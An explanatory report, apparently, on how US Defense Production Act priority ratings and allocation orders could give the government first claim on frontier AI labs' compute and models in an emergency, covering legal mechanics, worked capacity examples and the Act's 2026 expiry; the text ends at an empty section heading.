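# Emergency government priority over frontier AI compute and models under the Defense Production Act

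## What a government priority claim on an AI lab would be

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. Under its best-known power, the president can require a company to fill a defense order before any others. A priority claim on an AI lab would apply the same idea to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In a war or comparable emergency, government work would run on the lab's chips or models before ordinary customers' work. The claim could come from an order under the Act or from a contract the lab had signed beforehand, perhaps in a deal under which the government helps protect the lab from spies and hackers.

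### What a frontier lab runs on

A lab's scarcest input is usually compute, the capacity of specialised AI chips. Engineers call these chips accelerators because they multiply large tables of numbers far faster than an ordinary processor. One accelerator working for one hour supplies one accelerator-hour, so a thousand of them supply 24,000 in a day. The unit is rough, since a new chip does several times the work of an old one. In an emergency, a government can draw on stockpiles of masks or oil, but it cannot stockpile accelerator-hours, because any time a chip sits idle is lost.

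Labs use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by feeding enormous amounts of text, code and images through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A large training run occupies thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer customers' requests, and the load varies with the time of day. Both rely on many of the same chips, so a lab that has to find capacity quickly can slow its research, its service to customers, or both.

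Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without further help from the lab. They are attractive to steal because they fit on a handful of storage drives but may have cost the lab hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

AI labs rent much of their hardware from cloud companies, which own or lease data centers and sell computing by the hour or under multi-year contracts. OpenAI, for example, has rented heavily from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Cloud companies also sell some of the labs' models to their own customers. An emergency order might therefore have to cover two companies, one that controls the chips and one that controls the model weights.

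### Why governments help secure labs

Security support is public money, staff, facilities or intelligence that a government gives a lab to protect its weights and systems. The usual argument for it is market failure. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes this argument in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a proposal published by rebuilding.tech. He says the public has a strong interest in keeping powerful models out of hostile hands, but labs are racing each other, and one that spends enough to hold off the best state-backed hackers risks falling behind. Fist wants intelligence agencies to advise data center builders on theft and sabotage, and a government red team to attack the facilities to find their weak points. He also wants agencies to screen people in sensitive jobs, protect hardware shipments to data centers, help design secure buildings and networks, and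 fund research on making chips harder to attack.

In Fist's bargain, the government offers faster permits and help with financing power plants, and the firms make security commitments in return. The firms do not have to give the government priority use of their chips or models. An official might still ask for it, because public help would protect an asset whose profits go to private owners, and the government may need that asset badly in a crisis. It would also be odd for the government to spend public money protecting a model from an enemy and then have to wait its turn to use it in a war. But if labs already underinvest in security, adding this condition could lead some of them to refuse the help, and the public would lose the protection it wanted.

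### The Act in outline

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, after fighting broke out in Korea that June and the Truman administration sought wider powers over defense production. Congress modelled it on two War Powers Acts from the Second World War. According to Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in the Congressional Research Service history *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the original seven titles let the president put defense orders first, requisition property, fix wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, including Title II, which held the power to requisition. Without it, the Act gives the president no general power to take over a data center, or a set of model weights, as government property. The remaining compulsory power is to tell private owners whom to serve.

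The government's power to claim priority comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers priorities and allocations. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the uses included priority for vaccine-related contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I can also help a lab. Fist would use it to make manufacturers prioritize orders of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear for AI data centers.

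Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand the supply of things that national defense requires. Recent administrations have interpreted this power broadly. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million toward a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, out of a $1 billion fund that Congress had set aside in 2025 (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Title III could plausibly pay for security support too, since its section on loan guarantees covers efforts to "protect" services essential to national defense, and Fist proposes Title III loans, with security conditions, for data center power plants. In that case, the Act could provide both the government's help to a lab and its claim on the lab.

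Title VII contains the Act's definitions and various other powers, including one that lets the government bring competing companies together in voluntary agreements. President Trump used that power for munitions in June 2026, after finding a possible direct threat to national defense, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) described a Biden administration requirement under the Act that AI developers report safety test results to the government. That requirement did not make any lab give up capacity.

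Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done more than 50 times, often for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Congress backdated the 1991 renewal to cover the gap, but a company deciding whether to obey an order during a lapse cannot count on that. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11, 2026, and the president signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. At the end of November Congress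 had not settled what would follow. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap, into February or March, was the most likely outcome.

### Served first, redirected, or reserved

Priority claims differ in strength, as a hypothetical lab with 100,000 accelerators can illustrate. Running around the clock, the lab has 2.4 million accelerator-hours to use each day.

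A lab must schedule a rated order, meaning one that carries a government priority rating, ahead of unrated work. For example, the Pentagon could place a rated order for 240,000 accelerator-hours, a tenth of the lab's daily capacity, to translate a large volume of captured documents. Some customers would have to wait if the lab had too few idle chips, but the queue would return to normal once the job finished. The government would otherwise be an ordinary buyer, except that the lab could not refuse the order. Section 101(a) of the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) lets the president put a defense contract ahead of others and require any person capable of performing it to accept it.

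**Having capacity redirected.** During a pandemic, the president could direct 30 percent of the lab's accelerators to vaccine research for two weeks. Universities and drug companies might use all of the roughly 10 million accelerator-hours, since the government can choose the customers without being one. Under the same section, this is an allocation, a power that extends to "materials, services, and facilities." An allocation goes further than priority for a single order because it can reshape the lab's whole business for as long as it lasts. Congress did limit the power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet the need otherwise without appreciable hardship to civilians.

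A lab could reserve capacity for the government in advance by signing a peacetime agreement to supply, say, 5,000 accelerators within 24 hours of an activation, the formal step that makes delivery mandatory. In return, it would get a yearly fee or security support. US airlines make a roughly similar bargain in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, pledging aircraft for military emergencies in exchange for a share of the government's peacetime business. Leaving the reserved chips idle would waste almost 44 million accelerator-hours a year, so it would be cheaper for the lab to use them for work it can drop at a day's notice, such as experiments.

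"Strength" is a somewhat ambiguous way to compare these measures. An allocation intrudes most on the lab, but a reserve may intrude very little and still be more useful to a commander, because the parties have agreed on the amount, notice and price before an emergency. A rated order is quick to issue, but if the lab has never done that kind of government work, priority may not produce a useful answer that week.

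### A claim on compute and a claim on a model

A government that claims compute wants time on the machines. It might run its own software or another supplier's model, and it could get much the same thing from any company with similar chips. The firm that has to comply may well be a cloud company, in which case the lab would be one of the customers that lose their place in the queue.

A claim on a model is narrower than a claim on compute and harder to meet elsewhere. The government wants answers from one particular system, and usually only the lab and its hosting partners can provide them. The mildest version would put government requests first on the lab's existing service, under the same usage policy (the lab's contractual rules on what customers may do with its models) as other customers. A stronger version would require the lab to lift some of those rules or retrain the model for military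 work. The strongest would require it to hand over a copy of the weights.

Priority fits compute much better than it fits model weights. Chips serving the government cannot serve another customer at the same time, so the order of service matters. Copying the weights displaces no customer, so a demand for them looks more like the requisition power that lapsed in 1953 than like priority. The president could order the lab to retrain a model but could not use Section 101(a) to keep its engineers from quitting, because that section excludes contracts of employment.

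### When the government might use it

War is the original case for such a claim, and the government would probably want models for intelligence analysis, logistics, planning, and writing software in days instead of months. In a large cyberattack on hospitals, banks or the power grid, defenders would need models to find and repair flaws across thousands of systems at once, probably while private companies wanted the same help. In a pandemic, the government might use the claim to design drugs or forecast where beds and supplies will run short.

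The Act reaches all of these in principle. The findings in section 2 mention "military conflicts, natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism," along with the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which would seem to cover a serious cyberattack. Title I does not require an emergency, only that the president deem an order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" over the years. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a tool for wartime mobilization has become a general instrument of presidential economic intervention. The pipeline money supports that complaint somewhat, although it came from Title III, under which the government pays companies rather than compelling them.

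A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would limit the Title I priority power to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters, and public health emergencies. A pandemic would qualify through the health secretary's decision, but a cyberattack has no category of its own, so the president would have to declare a national emergency first. The bill had no Senate counterpart as of August.

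### Why anyone would negotiate

A negotiated right may look redundant if Title I already lets the president put a defense order first. The government also has other means of pressure. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, has vowed to use tools including export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Act itself came up around the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, as Grantham-Philips explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

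The existing powers have gaps. Congress wrote Title I with factories in mind, and it is uncertain how far it covers a model that runs on rented chips. As of early December 2026, much of the Act was also due to expire within days. A contract could set the quantity, notice and payment in advance, and the parties could rehearse it. It could also limit which emergencies count and what officials may do with the model, and a lab might value those limits more than any fee. However, customers would lose service during an activation, and a lab that depends on the state for its security might find it harder to refuse the state's other requests. It is still unclear how much a negotiated right would add to the government's existing powers, and at what price.

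## How a priority rating works

How much a contract could add depends on what the government can already do without one. Title I is only a few pages long, and most of the detail is in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the Commerce Department's rules for applying Title I to industry. These rules are in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 1,000 a day. The Defense Department places most of them because it routinely rates military equipment contracts.

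Suppose the Navy wants 400 servers for its ships by June 30. The manufacturer can build 1,000 servers in June and has promised 900 of them to commercial customers. Servers are goods, so this example avoids the harder question of whether a rating can apply to computing time.

### Placing the order

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the president's Title I powers among cabinet departments by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else, including servers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs DPAS, calls this remainder "industrial resources" in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The division is still changing. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities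 and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on December 4, sets out how that department will use Title I powers over energy that only the Energy Department previously held.

In 2008 the GAO reported that agencies lacked policies and guidance for using their Defense Production Act powers, and in 2009 Congress told every department with Title I authority to issue rules for both emergencies and normal times. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), which rewrote the rules on ratings and set new procedures for allocations. It updated the rules again with *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), which took effect that August.

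Commerce authorizes other agencies to rate their own contracts for programs on an approved list, so it does not approve each order. Each program has a symbol. A7 stands for electronic and communications equipment, so the Navy's contracting officer might mark the server order "DO-A7". Some agencies have more than one source of authority. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order, distinguishes between powers the department received from the president and powers it received from Commerce.

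A rated order needs a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that it is "certified for national defense use". For an urgent emergency order, the agency must also add a sentence giving the deadline for a reply, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations.

A DO rating puts the Navy's order ahead of all unrated orders and level with every other DO order. A DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for programs of the highest national priority, and the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has to approve it. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved it for the mine-resistant trucks that troops needed in Iraq.

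### Answering it and making room

The manufacturer must accept the order unless one of a few exceptions applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), it must answer a DO order within 15 working days and a DX order within 10, and it must give reasons for a refusal.

The agency can demand a much faster answer to emergency preparedness orders, within as little as six hours if a hazard has already struck or 12 hours if one is imminent. Disaster law defines a hazard to include accidental and "man-caused" events, so a large cyberattack could plausibly qualify. The short deadline applies only to the answer, and delivery still depends on the date in the order and on what the supplier can physically do.

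The manufacturer fills the Navy's order with its 100 uncommitted places in the June schedule and 300 taken from commercial customers, whose servers ship late even if some are already on the assembly line. The manufacturer has to reschedule only as much as the Navy's delivery date requires. If the Navy had asked for delivery in August and the plant had room then, no customer would have had to wait.

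Now suppose the Air Force places a DX order for 700 servers, also due on June 30. The manufacturer must accept it, because an earlier DO order is not a reason to turn down a DX order. It builds 700 servers for the Air Force and 300 for the Navy and ships none to its commercial customers that month. It must immediately tell the Navy that 100 servers will be late, explain why, and give a new date.

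If the Air Force's order were also DO, the manufacturer would instead have to refuse the June 30 date, because meeting it would interfere with the Navy order it had already accepted. It would also have to offer the earliest date it could meet, probably a few days into July. A supplier must likewise refuse any date it cannot meet and propose a later one, but it can never refuse a date because of promises to unrated customers.

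In other cases the supplier may refuse but does not have to, as long as it treats customers alike:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item or performs the service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.
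- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or the related Selective Service Act.

None of these is much help to a company that sells servers. An AI lab could more easily argue that the government wanted a service the lab does not perform.

The manufacturer must put the Navy's rating on its orders for processors, memory and power supplies. Those suppliers must do the same with their own suppliers, so a DO-A7 rating can reach a chip company that has never dealt with the Navy. Companies may leave the rating off small purchases if they can get the goods on time without it. They may not use it to buy more than the order needs or to get goods earlier than they need them. They also need specific permission from Commerce to use it to buy production equipment or expand a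 plant. A rating therefore mostly redirects existing output and does little to increase it.

If a supplier refuses a rated order or two rated orders conflict, the parties can ask the Commerce Department for help. The department can broker an agreement or issue a directive, which can take precedence even over a DX order.

### Prices, penalties and broken contracts

The manufacturer cannot charge the Navy more, or impose worse terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. This does not entitle the Navy to a discount, so if a shortage has doubled the market price of servers, the Navy may have to pay double. The statute also forbids wage or price controls unless Congress authorizes them. Compliance is easy to check for a standard server but harder for a product the company has never sold.

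A person who willfully violates Title I, or a rule or order under it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law appears to raise the maximum fine to $200,000 for a company, which is still small for a large manufacturer and negligible for a frontier lab. The threat of prison for individual managers probably matters more. So does the government's power to seek an injunction, since a company that defies a court order risks much larger penalties for contempt. Commerce seldom uses its formal tools. Its Bureau of Industry and Security reported in February 2026 that it had not issued an administrative subpoena, a demand for information or an inspection authorization in more than a decade. Companies that regularly sell to the Pentagon have other reasons to cooperate, but a company that does not want the government's business may be less willing.

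The commercial customers whose 300 servers are late might sue the manufacturer for breach of contract. Under Section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" issued under the Act. This gives the manufacturer a defense even if a court later finds the order invalid, so it does not have to settle the order's validity with the Navy before complying.

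Courts have applied this protection broadly in at least one major case. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, when military production had taken priority, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the manufacturer could rely on the Act even where officials had pressed for priority informally, without a formal rating on every order.

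Section 707 protects the manufacturer only from the consequences of complying. If 50 of the late servers were delayed by a faulty assembly line, the customers can still claim for those 50, and the parties may spend years arguing about what caused each delay. Section 707 also does not entitle the manufacturer to compensation for lost business. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated contracts asked the government to reimburse the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused, holding that Section 707 gives immunity but does not promise indemnity.

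Customers can still leave when their contracts allow it. A foreign customer might sue in its own country, where a court would decide how much weight to give an American statute. For a company with many overseas customers, this could be the largest gap in its legal protection.

### Allocation

If ratings cannot produce enough servers, Commerce can issue allocation orders. *Allocation Actions* (2026), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists three kinds. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. Commerce might, for instance, tell every server maker to keep 20 percent of its July output free. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as cutting production of one item or diverting materials to a different use. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific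 defense use.

Commerce can use allocation only when ratings would not meet the need, or when relying on them would severely disrupt normal economic activity for a long time. It must first write a plan that states the objective, the companies affected, the share of output it will take, the duration and the likely effect on civilians. The order must have start and end dates. Commerce must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and cannot make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That condition makes most sense when there are several suppliers. A company that cannot comply fully must say so and still do as much as it can.

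Section 101(b) of the Act requires findings about scarcity and hardship only when the government uses Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". A set-aside affecting a modest part of output might not go that far. But the requirement covers priorities as well as allocations, so officials could not avoid it by taking over a market through rated orders.

The subsection also refers only to a "material", whereas Section 101(a) covers materials, services and facilities, so a government lawyer could argue that controlling a service requires no findings. The Act's definition of materials weakens this argument because it includes services ancillary to their use. When findings are needed, Commerce's rules require the secretary to make them in writing and the president to approve them.

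The government used allocation heavily in the Korean War, when the Controlled Materials Plan divided up steel, copper and aluminum. It kept a smaller system for defense metals afterwards but has rarely used the power on a large scale. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves from leaving the country during the pandemic. In February 2026 Commerce reported that it had issued no allocation order of its own in over a decade.

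That changed in August 2026, when the department issued one for tungsten waste and scrap and for "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. From August 27, sellers had to allocate all their monthly sales of these materials to US buyers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, say the rule effectively prohibits exports without prior authorization.

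President Trump made both Section 101(b) findings on July 30 in the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026), and a binding order followed four weeks later. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026), justified the measure by citing the country's heavy reliance on imports. The process took longer for copper. Trump made the same findings for copper inputs and high-quality scrap in July 2025, but more than six months later the bureau was still seeking approval for the paperwork, which it expected to take 500 companies 18 hours each.

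The scrap order is a precedent for using allocation outside a war, but a limited one. Beveridge & Diamond's *New U.S. Restrictions on Export of Black Mass from Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) refers to it as a "100% domestic sales requirement". Sellers can choose any American buyer, and the order reserves none of the scrap for the Pentagon, so it works much like an export control. Taking over part of a company's working capacity and deciding who uses it would be considerably more intrusive.

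### What ends on December 11

The stopgap funding law changed only the date in Section 717, the expiry provision, judging by the Senate Appropriations Committee's text. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House cleared it 370 to 48, GovConWire reported. If Congress does not act before December 11, the government will lose its general power to rate or allocate under Title I, along with its powers under Title III and most of Title VII.

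Four sections have no expiry date:

- Section 104, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval and restricts the use of Title I for chemical and biological weapons.
- Section 707, the liability protection.
- Section 708, which allows voluntary agreements among competitors.
- Section 721, under which the government reviews foreign investment for threats to national security.

Section 101(c) lets the president order priorities and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies, after making specific findings. A 1975 energy law keeps this power in force even if the rest of the Act expires, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. The Interior Department's new rule relies on both this power and the Act's general defense priority power. If the Act lapses, the department could keep using the rules based on Section 101(c) but would lose the general power over energy.

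Expiry would probably not cancel the Navy's order, because Section 717 preserves contracts and commitments that the government made under the Act before it ended. New orders would be a problem because, although Section 707 would still be in force, a manufacturer that obeyed a rating dated December 12 might have to persuade a court that the order was issued under the Act.

The Pentagon would have a fallback in the Selective Service Act, which lets the government place compulsory orders with a factory or mine for the armed forces. Its penalties are heavier than the Defense Production Act's, with a maximum of three years in prison and a $50,000 fine (eCFR, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, 2025). It also lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses, which the Defense Production Act no longer allows. The priority power that Commerce administers under the Selective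 Service Act covers materials and facilities but not services, which are mostly what an AI lab sells.

An agency with the authority to rate an order still needs money to pay for it. The stopgap law, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars the Defense Department from using its general funding to start projects that had no money in fiscal 2026. The Navy could keep buying servers under an existing program, but a first purchase of a new AI service might have to wait for Congress, whatever its rating.

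### The bill to limit Title I to emergencies

H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved in April, would make a more lasting change than another extension because it would limit the Title I priority power to emergencies. Under current law, the Navy can rate its server order in peacetime, with no emergency. If the new condition also applied to routine military purchases, most of the roughly 1,000 ratings a day would require an emergency declaration.

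Such a declaration may be easy to obtain. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, and the Department of the Interior was still relying on it in December 2026 to justify its new rule. Presidents have extended other national emergencies for decades by renewing them every year. Unless the bill required the emergency to be connected to the order, a president could satisfy it with a declaration made years earlier for another reason. The bill would still require the president to put a claim of emergency on the public record, which current law does not.

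Time limits might restrain the government more. An amendment to the annual defense bill, submitted in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), would stop the government from controlling the general distribution of a civilian material for more than a year. The president could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defense. The amendment would also remove the words that let the energy power in Section 101(c) override the rest of the Act. The August scrap order would fit within the limit because it runs for exactly one year. Commerce can now extend that order on its own authority, but under the amendment the president would have to justify an extension to Congress.

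## Priority over compute

In an emergency, the government would probably prefer time on machines that are already running to new servers, because it could start using the running machines within days. Rented computing time does not fit easily into Title I.

### Is an accelerator-hour a service?

The priority clause of Section 101(a) covers "contracts or orders" without limiting what they are for. Only the allocation clause mentions "materials, services, and facilities." Under the statute alone, the president could therefore give priority to almost any defense contract for computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules are narrower. They cover only "industrial resources," the materials, services and facilities left to Commerce, so they cover accelerator-hours only if those fall into one of these categories.

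Rented computing time fits poorly within the Defense Production Act's definition of "materials." Section 702 lists raw materials, commodities, components and products, which covers a chip but not time on it. The definition also includes "ancillary" services, and a government lawyer could argue that renting out a chip is one of them, but the customer is buying only the rental and never receives the chip.

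"Services" is a better fit. Congress defined the term as "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" various activities, including the use of an industrial resource and "other national defense programs and activities." That last phrase could cover most of what the Pentagon buys. A cloud company might object that "effort" means human work, whereas a rented accelerator runs mostly unattended. But the definition also includes moving people and goods by civil transportation, and a customer who books space on a cargo plane is also paying largely for the use of an expensive machine.

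The government could also argue that the data center is a facility, a term that covers most buildings and "services relating to the use of" them. This argument would be most useful in an allocation, where the government might claim a share of a whole site.

Compute therefore probably falls within the Act, most naturally as a service, though this appears untested in court. In a large allocation, the cloud company might itself argue that its computing hours are ancillary to a material, because the president might then have to make the findings on scarcity and hardship.

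The definition of services also covers the use of a "critical technology item," and the president can designate any technology as critical if it is essential to national defense. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* reported that a revised national security technology strategy put less emphasis on data centers. According to ServerNews' *ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026), a Russian report crediting Tom's Hardware, the White House cut its list of critical technologies from 18 categories to 14, dropping advanced cloud services. That list does not appear to be a designation under the Act, and the broader wording about defense programs does not depend on it, but the change would help a cloud company that wanted to fight an order.

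The eCFR bars Commerce from applying its priority rules to communications services covered by a 2012 executive order on emergency communications. A priority rating might therefore secure the machines but not the long-distance links that carry data to them, which officials would have to arrange separately.

### Ratings for cloud and software so far

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that agencies regularly use the priority power for defense purchases, "including software and IT services." He considers this authority well established but gives no examples, and public ones are hard to find.

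The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main cloud contract, would be an obvious candidate for a priority rating. Amazon's version is in Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), which shows a total award amount of $9 billion. The form has one box for marking the contract as a rated order and another for the rating. Both appear blank in the published copy, although a tick could have been lost in scanning. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon bought the service without priority.

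The Pentagon could add a rating to an unrated order later, which would be much faster than negotiating a new contract. The supplier must give the order preference from the day it receives the change. But if a framework contract has no delivery dates, a rating on it would not by itself reserve any machines. Each purchase order under the contract must include a delivery date, and it counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it.

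### Who receives the order

The cloud companies that rent chips to labs may already work for the Pentagon. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main cloud providers, are defense contractors, as Rozenshtein pointed out on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that Amazon Web Services also runs government clouds at several classification levels.

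If the government wants only computing time, it would normally send the order to the cloud company. The company sells computing time, so it could not claim that it does not perform the service. An AI lab renting from the company would be one of its unrated customers, and might first learn of the order when the company took away some of the lab's machines. The Act's liability protection would cover the company for delays that result from compliance.

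The rules do not specify which unrated customers should lose their machines first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so a cloud company could fill the whole order with machines rented to a rival lab and keep the ones it uses for its own research. The rule against discrimination protects rated orders, so it would not help the lab. The lab would have to rely on its rental contract and argue that the order had not forced the provider to choose its machines.

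An order to the lab for raw compute time is more likely to fail, because a lab that sells model outputs may never have sold compute time separately. Its rental contract might also forbid it from subleasing the machines.

If the government wants answers from a lab's model, it has to go to the lab or to a cloud company that hosts the model. A lab that needs more compute hours to fill a rated order must pass the rating to its cloud provider, and the rating would bind the provider too.

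That works only if the rental is a service. If it is a lease of production equipment, the lab may need special permission first. Commerce defines production equipment to include capital equipment that is used in "furnishing services," costs at least $2,500 and should last more than a year. An AI accelerator meets the cost and lifespan tests. An agency in a hurry could avoid this argument by placing one rated order with the lab and another with the cloud company.

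Priority ratings have no legal authority abroad, so it is harder for the government to get priority on computers outside the country. The Pentagon has arrangements with 16 countries, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, that let it request priority from their companies. It is less clear whether an American cloud company would have to use its own foreign data centers to fill an order it received at home.

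### Chips later, hours now

The government would order chips from a company such as Nvidia or from a server manufacturer. The talk in November 2026 of directing Nvidia's production concerned this kind of supply. A rating moves the government's order up the queue but does not shorten the months it takes to make and install the hardware. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and Taiwan is not among the 16 countries with Pentagon arrangements. Nvidia could give the government the first chips it received but could not use a US rating to compel the factories to make more.

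The chips then need a building and a lot of electricity. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that President Trump issued two determinations under the Act in April 2026, covering grid infrastructure and large-scale energy infrastructure. The determinations may eventually help power new data centers, but they would not give a government team computing time right away.

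An order for computing time on machines already running can take effect quickly, but the government keeps no hardware when it ends. It can also interrupt a service that customers are using that day, whereas priority for chips delays cloud companies and labs that are waiting for new hardware.

A rated order for compute hours does not automatically give a cloud company priority in buying more accelerators, because the rules limit the use of ratings to buy production equipment. The rules also require special permission for "computers when not used as production items." An order for hours therefore mostly takes capacity from other users, at least at first.

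### A worked example

A hypothetical cloud company runs a site with 100,000 accelerators, of which 55,000 handle inference, 35,000 handle training and 10,000 are idle. None of the work has a priority rating, and the company has no grounds for refusing a rated order.

The Pentagon places a DO-rated order for 20,000 accelerators, starting the next morning. The company uses its 10,000 idle accelerators and takes another 10,000 from training rather than inference, because a training run can usually wait, while customers notice a slow chatbot immediately.

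Two days later, the company receives a DX order for 50,000 accelerators. It takes the remaining 25,000 from training and 25,000 from inference. The DO order is unaffected because the company has enough unrated work to displace.

| Use of the site | At the start | After the DO order | After the DX order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference | 55,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 |
| Training | 35,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
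| Idle | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| DO order | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| DX order | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

If the DX order had been for 90,000 accelerators, the company would have had to take all 80,000 still on unrated work and 10,000 from the DO order.

The delivery date matters as much as the rating. Suppose the DO customer needs 20,000 accelerators for a week, or 3.36 million accelerator-hours. If the job can run on half as many accelerators and the customer can wait two weeks, the company can use its 10,000 idle accelerators without interrupting other customers. An agency that specifies when it needs the results will cause much less disruption than one that requests all the capacity immediately.

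The outcome could differ if a lab owned the site, because of the exception for things a company makes or does mainly for its own use. If the lab had sold 55 percent of its accelerator time over the past two years and used the rest for its own research, it could argue that it owed the government no more than 55,000 accelerators, fewer than the 70,000 the two orders together require. Commerce can override this exception, and the government might argue that selling model answers is a different business from selling accelerator time.

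### What the arithmetic leaves out

Accelerators are less interchangeable than they appear in the table. During a long training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other information needed to continue. Stopping the run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, perhaps an hour's worth or less.

Shrinking a training run is harder than stopping it. Engineers divide the model and its data among a particular number of linked machines, and changing that number can require them to reconfigure and test the system. If all 35,000 training accelerators were working on one model, taking 10,000 might stop the other 25,000 as well, perhaps for a day or more. A company with several smaller runs could pause some and leave the others alone. A large run needs a block of machines on the same fast network, so scattered free machines may not be enough to restart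 it when the government's job ends.

Inference is usually easier to move, since the company can load the model at another site and send requests there if that site has spare capacity and suitable chips. Software tuned for Nvidia's accelerators may need considerable work before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's own chips.

The government also has to transfer its own software and data. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours at full speed. In a one-day emergency, that delay could use up most of the benefit of priority. Preparing the software and uploading a test dataset in peacetime would help more than a higher priority rating.

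The operator also has to clear the previous customer's data from the machines, separate the government's network traffic from everyone else's, and control which employees can see the new work. Cloud companies do this routinely because they rent the same hardware to many customers, but a lab that built a site only for itself may never have needed to.

The most serious limit concerns classified work. The Pentagon's contract with Amazon has separate line items for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret cloud services, and divides the unclassified services by "impact level," a scale of how sensitive the data are. Even with a priority rating, an ordinary data center would need accreditation (formal approval), separate networks and cleared staff before it could handle Secret data, and meeting those requirements could take months.

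In a war, the military might have a legal claim on 100,000 commercial accelerators and still be short of classified computing. Classified cloud services have few commercial customers, so a rated order for them would probably displace other government work. Commercial sites would be more useful for jobs such as searching open-source software for flaws or testing vaccine designs on data that are not secret.

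### The Mythos dispute

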